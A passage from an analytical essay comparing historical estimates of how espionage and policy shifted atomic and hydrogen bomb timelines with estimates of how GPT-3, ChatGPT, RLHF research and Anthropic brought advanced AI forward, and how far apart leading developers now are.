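Einstein, the most famous person in this history, was perhaps one of the least important to it. Wellerstein argues that physicists did not need his equation E = mc² to design a bomb, since they could calculate the energy from the force with which the two halves of a split atom repel each other. Without Einstein, other physicists would probably have discovered relativity a little later. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, but by early 1941 the committee had not convinced anyone that a bomb was worth building. Wellerstein thinks that without the push from Britain, a bomb by the summer of 1945 was unlikely.

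Oliphant mattered because he arrived when the programme had stalled. Britain wanted an answer to its report and could have sent somebody else, perhaps a few months later. But Germany surrendered three months before Hiroshima, and the planned invasion of Japan was three months after it, so a few months was enough to affect who suffered the first atomic attack, or whether anyone did.

### What spying saved the Soviet Union

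The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the United States. Ord reports that spying probably saved it one or two years, and Burr (2009), in a briefing for the National Security Archive, gives the same figure. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on research by the historian David Holloway, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence from abroad.

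Spies gave the Soviet Union 10,000 typed pages of material, by one Soviet estimate. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, sent detailed plans of the implosion bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years, mainly because their scientists learned of the plutonium route to a bomb in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans published an official account of their project.

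Two years' notice may have advanced the Soviet programme by less than two years. In 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the country waste money. Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources only after Hiroshima. Uranium was also scarce, and the head of the Soviet programme thought that ore captured in Germany had brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If the uranium shortage held up the work, plans for a bomb would have saved less time than the number of documents suggests. An estimate that spying saved between one and two years seems reasonable, but it depends on guessing how fast Soviet engineers would have solved the same problems on their own.

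The most valuable information was that a bomb would work at all, and after August 1945 every government knew this without spying. Governments had hesitated because they might spend huge sums and get nothing. The Soviet bomb therefore came sooner partly because the United States had already built one. If the United States had never done so, the first bomb might have come much more than four years later.

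### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Without spying, the test would probably have come between the summer of 1950 and the summer of 1951, after the invasion. Spying therefore affected the invasion only if Stalin would have refused to support it without a bomb.

Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean leader Kim Il-Sung's plan. As evidence, he quotes the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who found Stalin "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". This phrase covers more than the bomb. Most American troops had left South Korea in the summer of 1949, and Communists had won the civil war in China that October, which gave North Korea a powerful friend across the border. Either event could explain Stalin's greater confidence in the spring of 1950.

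There is also evidence against the claim. Stalin had blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway found signs that the 1949 test did not make Stalin feel secure. He had little reason to, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. The bomb may have made it somewhat easier for Stalin to agree, but he probably would have agreed without it.

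The effect on American policy is easier to establish. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the test in August 1949 came as a shock. President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and in April a report called NSC 68 urged a huge increase in military spending. Both would probably have come later if the Soviet test had. But if the Korean War had still broken out, it would have been a strong reason to spend more, and the delay might have been only months. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union would have been rivals with large arsenals in either case, and any lasting difference would have been in Korea.

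### A monopoly that did not bring dominance

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it built very few of them. According to Carnegie Quarterly, it had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin knew from Fuchs how small the numbers were. The Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Nine equally deadly attacks would have killed about 1.3 million people, and the Soviet Union had just won a war in which some 27 million of its people died.

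American officials also had no clear plan for benefiting from the monopoly. Some hoped the bomb would be a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe. Stalin expected threats and decided to show that they would not work, so his negotiators became more stubborn. Holloway thinks this contributed to the collapse of the wartime alliance.

Some people have thought the United States could still have gained lasting control, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two ways. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to attack any country that tried to make its own, which Bertrand Russell and von Neumann both once favoured. Or it could have offered to give up its monopoly to a strong international authority. The American government did propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in a form the Soviet Union rejected. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to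 involve the Soviets before anybody used the bomb. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill dismissed the idea. Holloway doubts that greater openness would have been enough, because Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious solution.

An American threat of force would have been weak in 1946 but much stronger a few years later. By the usual count, the United States had about 170 bombs in 1949, 300 in 1950 and more than 800 in 1952. Soviet spying may have mattered most because of this growth. If it saved the Soviet Union two years, it shortened the American monopoly from six years to four. The two lost years would have been far more valuable to the United States than the first four, because its arsenal was becoming large enough to destroy most of a country's cities.

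Even then, an American president would have had to be willing to kill millions of people in peacetime, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe in response. After Nagasaki, while the war was still going on, Truman had ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. More of the evidence points to a longer monopoly bringing another two years of tense negotiation, though it could have ended in American dominance.

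### York's argument about the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a small atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The American decision to develop it is unusual because Herbert York, a physicist and former director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out, with dates, what a delay would have changed. His analysis appears in a magazine article and in his book *The Advisors*.

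In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the US government not to make an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. But it believed existing atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, and most members feared the hydrogen bomb might become a means of genocide. Teller and other supporters replied that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, so an American refusal would at best make the United States a second-class power. Truman sided with the supporters. In November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, Mike, which was roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

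In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York supposes that Truman had taken the committee's advice and that the Soviet Union had not followed his example. In August 1953 the Soviet Union would still have tested the same bomb, which got part of its energy from fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The United States would have detected the fusion at once and started a crash programme. York thinks the programme would have taken 25 to 32 months, compared with the actual 33, because by 1953 the United States had better computers and more experience with small fusion reactions. He considers two possible dates for the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb.

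| History | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, because going from a first test to a large number of weapons takes years, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which it tested in the same month as Mike. Mike released 20 times as much energy, but the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so Mike would have flattened only about seven times as much ground. York concludes that people who predicted disaster were almost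 certainly wrong.

York's most probable case depends on the claim that the Mike test helped the Soviet Union. He thought the test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues. Records that came to light after the Cold War cast doubt on this. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports evidence from the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. They kept working on an unsuccessful design until early 1954, more than a year after the test, and only then found one that worked. Still, Truman's decision and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent, so without them the Soviet bomb would probably have come somewhat later. If the delay would have been short, history would have looked more like York's worst case. His conclusion about American security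 still holds, because he argued that even the worst case was safe.

The American dates are uncertain too. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea in early 1951, while preparing for a test that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe, who doubted that the Soviet Union was close to a hydrogen bomb, called the discovery accidental, in which case a programme starting in 1953 might have taken much longer than York allowed. Teller thought that others could have reached it by improving the earlier designs, which would mean that Soviet scientists didn't need an American example. York's most probable case requires the idea to be hard to find in Moscow and fairly easy to find in America, which is possible but needs more support than he gave it.

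York also measured security mainly by counting weapons. He noted that most American politicians treated the Soviet test of 1949 as a great surprise, although most atomic scientists had estimated at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. If the Soviet hydrogen bomb had come first, even by a few weeks, it could have caused a much bigger panic, and the American government might have built more weapons than it did.

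On any of York's dates, both countries would have had hydrogen bombs by 1960, so delaying the American programme by about three years would probably have made little lasting difference. However, York saw a chance, which he put at much less than even, that the two countries would have agreed not to develop the hydrogen bomb at all. By the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in limiting weapons than Truman and Stalin had been.

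Such an agreement would have been much easier to make before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee had advised that only a full-scale explosion could show whether a design worked, and two of its members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, thought that other countries would very probably detect a test. A ban on testing could therefore have kept both the United States and the Soviet Union from having a hydrogen bomb they could rely on, without inspectors in either country. After its test in November 1952, the United States knew how to build one, and a ban could not have removed that knowledge.

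## How far AI companies have moved the date

Historians can estimate how much time spying saved the Soviet Union because many of the archives are open and the contest ended long ago. AI companies are still competing and keep most of their records secret, but people have tried to estimate how much earlier AI systems arrived because of a particular company or decision. The most detailed attempts date from 2022 and 2023, so they reflect what people knew then.

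### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other organisations obtained similar models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a better one within seven months. Outside researchers waited 23 months for access to an equally good one, which came from Meta.

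The seven-month gap between GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher probably understates how long DeepMind would have taken without GPT-3, because DeepMind knew about GPT-3 while it was working on Gopher. Cottier guessed that this knowledge sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18. Adding that to the seven months suggests that without GPT-3, DeepMind would have had a comparable model about 13 months after the date GPT-3 appeared, with a range of 8 to 25.

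Cottier also estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. He combined three methods, giving most weight to the second.

| Method | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in the computing power used for training | 25 | 30% | 7.5 months |
| The same trend, allowing for a model that used ten times the average | 2 | 50% | 1.0 months |
| A remark by a researcher who had trained large models | 12 | 20% | 2.4 months |
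| Total | | | 10.9 months |

Cottier rounded this to 11 months, with a range of 5 to 17. The range looks too narrow, since it leaves out the central figures from both trend methods. Nearly 70% of the answer comes from the first method, although he thought it probably gave too late a date. The two trend methods give different results because one compares GPT-3 with a typical model and the other compares it with an unusually expensive one. Choosing between them means judging whether somebody else would soon have spent as much, which is most of what he was trying to estimate.

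Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper, though GPT-3 did add "an organizational push". But Irving had come from OpenAI, and according to the journalist Karen Hao's book about that company, he brought a memo arguing for larger language models and circulated it at DeepMind. So DeepMind would probably have had a large language model by 2021 even without GPT-3, though perhaps not if OpenAI hadn't existed.

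Publishing GPT-3's technical details seems to have mattered less than showing that the model worked, just as governments learned from Hiroshima mainly that a bomb would work. Cottier estimated that knowing the settings OpenAI had used would save anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, or some $440,000. Knowing them probably helped EleutherAI, a collective whose members mostly worked part-time, finish its own model two weeks sooner. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have saved two months, but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and more experienced ones.

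Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less in future than they did in 2022, and at least one later event fits that prediction. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast the AI company Anthropic was progressing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

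### ChatGPT and human feedback

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

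He thought that other people would have adopted the method sooner or later. As a wild guess, he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (Three tenths of a percent of three years is just over three days.)

In the comments, Oliver Habryka argued that the release of ChatGPT had done much more than that. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable, but it turned out that Habryka was defining AI investment very broadly, as $200 billion to $500 billion a year. On that definition $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was happy to accept it. They still disagreed about what it did to the date:

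- Christiano thought that 2% to 5% more investment would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he put the effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.
- Habryka thought this particular money would do three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. His estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

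Christiano also objected that if every important event gets credit for $10 billion, the credits add up to far more than the total. He later withdrew part of this objection. Independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them, each pushing investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. Many events could therefore each have had a $10 billion effect.

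They also disagreed about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano thought that training a model on well-written sample conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT drew so much attention because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. He thought Microsoft had built it without RLHF, which would be good evidence that the method mattered, but he was an outsider guessing at how Microsoft had trained it.

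Later events make the lower estimate look a little harder to defend. By Hao's account, Google's leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT and later merged their two AI laboratories, Meta's chief executive committed the company to the race, and Chinese investors began paying for very large models. Christiano could reply that the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have set off most of this anyway. Nobody can test that, because ChatGPT had already drawn everyone's attention by then.

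### Anthropic's first two years

Several researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, saying that they wanted to put safety first. In 2023 a commenter on an online forum guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The commenter reasoned that OpenAI had no other serious competitor, so without Anthropic it could have waited longer before releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4, and would have been under less pressure to add features.

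The comment gave no evidence about why OpenAI chose those dates. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, so OpenAI may have expected a rival product before one existed. But in April 2022 Google had announced a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, which also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

The guess covers a period when Anthropic had barely started selling products, and the company has since become one of the leading AI developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's effect on the date could now be much larger than it was in 2023, and we can learn little about it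 from an estimate based on two product releases.

### The two years before GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, which Barnett and colleagues estimate was about two years after the necessary computing power became available. They infer the earlier date, around 2020, from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, but their essay doesn't show the calculation.

This gap measures only how long the first developer took after the model became feasible, not the replacement time. It limits how much sooner anyone could have built GPT-4, but a short gap doesn't guarantee a short wait for the second developer.

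Suppose several similar companies could have trained such a model, each with the same constant chance of doing so in any month, and the first did so after two years on average. The second would follow an average of two and a half years later if there were five companies, or four years later if there were two. In practice, falling prices and the first company's success would shorten the wait. Still, a two-year gap by itself suggests that another company would have taken years longer, which is more than enough to matter if an opportunity is about to end.

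The argument also assumes that companies will invest. Even when enough chips exist, a company still has to gather them to train a large model. Hao reports that when OpenAI planned GPT-3, researchers considered a model large if it needed a few dozen chips, and that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wanted to use all ten thousand in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work. Nvidia's revenue also depends on such decisions, because it makes more chips when people want to train larger models. If fewer people had believed in large models, the computing power might have become available later.

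The argument also takes the ideas behind GPT-4 as given, much as Ogburn and Thomas took the railway and the electric motor as given. GPT-4 needed the transformer, which Google researchers had invented. It also helped to know that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which OpenAI researchers, Amodei among them, showed in a January 2020 paper.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark recalls walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, when they felt they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there". Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, is not a neutral witness, and people who were right early tend to remember being alone in their view. But if his memory is accurate, computing power was less scarce in 2019 than people who believed it was worth buying in such large amounts.

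### From a product to transformative AI

The estimates for ChatGPT and Anthropic concern the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but most of the evidence concerns products. The forum commenter assumed that shifting a product's arrival by a month shifts transformative AI's by almost a month, which the post's author called a big leap.

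A simple calculation shows what the step requires. Suppose that a release raises the pace of AI progress by a fraction g, and that without it the world would have gone m months before something else raised the pace equally. Work that would have taken those m months now takes m ÷ (1 + g), so

months gained = m × g ÷ (1 + g)

If nothing else would ever have had the same effect, m is all the time that would have remained before transformative AI. The last column of the table assumes ten years.

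| Rise in the pace of progress | Same rise would have come 3 months later | 12 months later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 days | 1 week | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 8 days | 1.1 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 4 months | 3.3 years |

If something else would soon have had the same effect as a release, the release always brings the technology forward by less time than that effect would otherwise have taken to happen. It can bring the technology forward by more only if it changed something that would otherwise have stayed different for much longer, such as the number of companies competing.

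GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on its own, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that ChatGPT raised the pace of progress by between 7% and 36% during those 15 weeks. Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks would require the pace to have more than doubled, and his upper figure of 16 weeks is longer than the whole gap. His estimate therefore depends on ChatGPT having had effects that GPT-4 would not have had. He suggested some, worrying that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft into direct competition and that two such large companies would make AI harder to regulate.

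In the exchange about Anthropic, the post gave several reasons to expect a small gain. Research would have continued whether or not OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the companies that mattered most already had plenty of money. A later release would also have delayed attention from politicians, partly offsetting any benefit for people hoping to slow AI down. The main uncertainty was how investors behave. If they need time to react once they become excited, exciting them three months earlier brings their money in up to three months earlier. If they respond to how capable the best models are, releasing a chatbot early makes little difference as long as GPT-4's release date stays the same.

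The commenter replied that three to five months was more likely a lower bound, because early money, talent and demand for chips build on each other. This is possible, but the author asked why starting all of these three months earlier should speed up the whole process by more than three months, if they were nearly certain to happen eventually. The comment doesn't really answer that. A lasting change in the number of competitors would be a better answer, and Anthropic might be an example.

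A delay may also produce an overhang, a stock of unused inputs such as computing power that builds up while people wait and could make later progress faster. Christiano used this as an argument against holding back. If companies had scaled up more slowly, he argued, they would have started later with cheaper chips and made up some of the lost time, perhaps in a more sudden and dangerous way. Critics answer that the boom led Nvidia to design better chips and make more of them, so less unused computing power would have built up without it. Both effects are real, and their relative size is unknown. When a critic asked one supporter of the companies how to account for the extra chips, the supporter still thought that earlier language models meant a slower final stage. The critic admitted to having no sound way of modelling it.

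### The case for taking part

AI companies usually justify building systems they consider dangerous by saying that others would build them anyway and that it is better for careful developers to be at the front. Anthropic has made the second argument in most detail. In 2023 it published a policy of not releasing models above certain capability levels until its safety measures were strong enough. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied the policy and governments eventually made something like it compulsory. CA23 (2026) mostly criticizes the company in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but accepts that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

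Remmelt Ellen disputes the first reason in a history of Anthropic's founders that he describes as unbalanced. He points out that the founders, who started the company to make AI safe, had earlier done much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He relies on Hao, who found that other companies didn't put unlimited money into large models until after ChatGPT. Google's head of AI research proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT had alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology that expensive without saying exactly what it was for. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

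He goes too far in claiming that nobody else was prepared to train models on this scale, since DeepMind did so within months of GPT-3 and Google did so before ChatGPT. But Google had not released LaMDA, one of its language models, and a former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason. Google in 2022 was in some ways like Elisha Gray, who had a working design but no product. Ellen's estimate is therefore more plausible for the date of a popular chatbot than for the date of the underlying technology.

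Critics also doubt that careful developers stay careful once they are among the leaders. Ellen gives Anthropic some credit for withholding Claude in 2022 and calls it less reckless than OpenAI. But in July 2023 Anthropic released a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, three times ChatGPT's limit at the time, and in 2024 it was the first to release one that could operate a web browser. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

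In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers also accuse the company of dropping, in February 2026, its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic launched the largest share offering in history, which raised more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

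The signatories accuse Anthropic of saying one thing and doing another, which could be fair even if Anthropic had not changed the date. Their statement doesn't estimate what would have happened without the company. They include safety researchers who want AI to slow down and accelerationists who want it developed as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic did harm by bringing AI forward.

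A defender of the February decision can argue that a company that pauses alone will fall behind without making anyone much safer. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* replies that weaker commitments speed up development, which then gives every company a reason to weaken them further. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

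The companies' two reasons need different kinds of evidence. To support "It would have happened anyway," a company has to show that other developers had the money, the people and the intention to build the same thing, and would have had them without its example. DeepMind's work in 2019 is evidence of this kind, though Irving's memo weakens it. "Our presence changes the result" needs evidence of a difference that remains after other developers have caught up, such as a safety practice that rivals adopted because of Anthropic and then kept, or a law that would have failed without its support.

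Evidence for the first claim can make the second harder to defend. If rivals are only weeks behind, a company that withdrew would hardly delay anything, but one that stayed would have only weeks to use its lead for safety. According to CA23, Anthropic plans to race ahead and then use its lead for safety research, but that lead will probably be less than a month. Anthropic could still be right about the second claim, because influence through research, laws or example doesn't require a lead of any particular length. Its 2023 policy would be stronger evidence for that claim if the company had kept its promise to pause even if others didn't.

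## Whether a few years would change who controls advanced AI

The leading AI companies seem to be only months apart, so a shift of a few years in when transformative AI arrives would be much larger than any company's lead. But if every developer shifted by the same amount, the same one might still get there first. Whether the shift would change who ends up in control depends on how much advantage a lead gives, what people would do with the extra time, whether developers would later make up the delay, and which elections or agreements happened in the meantime.

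### How far apart the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026).

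Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. A gap of eight points therefore probably corresponds to about four months. By that measure, Gemini 4 Argon was about four months behind Claude Fable 5.2, although Google may have had something better by then. Amodei similarly wrote, in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

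Chinese developers are usually further behind. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 onwards, every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. But some recent gaps are smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

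The measured gap also depends on the test. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Models may have seen the public questions during training, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

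These figures all compare released models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that the leading companies also have stronger models that they use only internally (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between their best models is larger than the gap between their released ones.

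### Whether the leaders are pulling away

A four-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. The best evidence of a change in pace is METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

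When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. Todd had thought in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely. METR's later evidence counts against both, but METR had to leave most of that evidence out, so outsiders can't check it.

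If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find ways to use it better. If the growth of computing power stays the same, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from more computing power. To double the total,

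speed-up needed in methods = (2 − s) ÷ (1 − s)

The required speed-up in methods is 2.5 times if s is a third and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of experiments doesn't change, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between 4 and 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use them up, which brings Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour to about 10.

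Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. That agreement may be partly luck, since Todd notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

Whether this help widens the lead depends on whether the follower gets it too, as in Kokotajlo's revised argument. If only the leader doubled its pace, a follower four months behind would be 16 months behind after a year, measured in months of work at the old pace. If both doubled on the same day, the gap would still be four months of such work. A company that uses its best models internally before anyone else can use them is closer to the first case.

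But OpenAI seems to have sped up too. In November its chief scientist published figures for loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss falls as the predictions get better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 until then. So Anthropic has probably not left OpenAI behind, and the latest gaps for open-weight models don't clearly show followers falling further behind either. A leader may be pulling ahead out of public view, but there is little public evidence of this so far.

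### From test scores to power

Neither measure shows how much a company could do with its lead. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). No one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, either, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

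The capability indexes did not show the same sudden break. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but calls this only a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The indexes are also limited because most of their tests have clear right answers, and it is unclear whether eight more points would be enough to disable another country's computers or win over its voters.

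A model can be dangerous even if it isn't the best. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Barry found that the same model was six to seven months behind the best on cybersecurity. The companies ahead of it were therefore not the only ones with models capable of this kind of attack, but they might have had several months to find and fix the same weaknesses first.

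Computing power matters as well as model quality, because it limits how many copies of a model a country or company can run. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. If a Chinese company matched the best American model, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. Measuring the gap between the two countries' models in months leaves out this advantage. But several competing companies share the American chips, and the US government can regulate all of them. An American lead over China is therefore more likely to affect the balance between the two governments than to let one company control either of them.

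### Time with strong models to study

A later date would help people prepare only if they could use the extra time. Some people argue that the years before the first capable language models were of little use for making AI safe, because nobody knew what kind of system to study. They say the useful time is the interval between those models and transformative AI. If OpenAI brought both dates forward by two years, the interval stayed the same and, by this argument, little useful time was lost.

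The strength of this argument depends on how useful the earlier years would have been. Suppose that a year without strong models is worth a fraction r of a year with them. If language models come x years earlier and transformative AI comes y years earlier,

change in useful preparation = x × (1 − r) − y

The table gives the change in years of preparation with strong models, or their equivalent.

| Language models earlier by | Transformative AI earlier by | Earlier years worthless (r = 0) | Worth half as much (r = 0.5) | Worth as much (r = 1) |
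|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 years | 1 year | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 year | 2 years | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

If language models are useful enough to drive the rest of the work, they may always arrive a fairly predictable time before transformative AI, as in the top row. Then an early start does no harm, provided the earlier years were worthless. That is a strong assumption, because universities could have trained more researchers in those years, and some of their ideas would have been useful later.

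The interval could also end sooner. If AI doubles the pace of research, the interval's final two years of work would take one. Researchers would then have half as long to study the strongest models, which are probably the most worth studying. If AI sped up safety research equally, the shorter interval might contain just as much safety work, but people would still have less time to check that work and decide how to respond.

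Preparing for a dispute over control probably depends more on calendar time than safety research does, because legislatures work on their own schedules. But a legislature may not act until it sees a strong model, so the years after the first strong models appear are likely to be the most productive for this work too.

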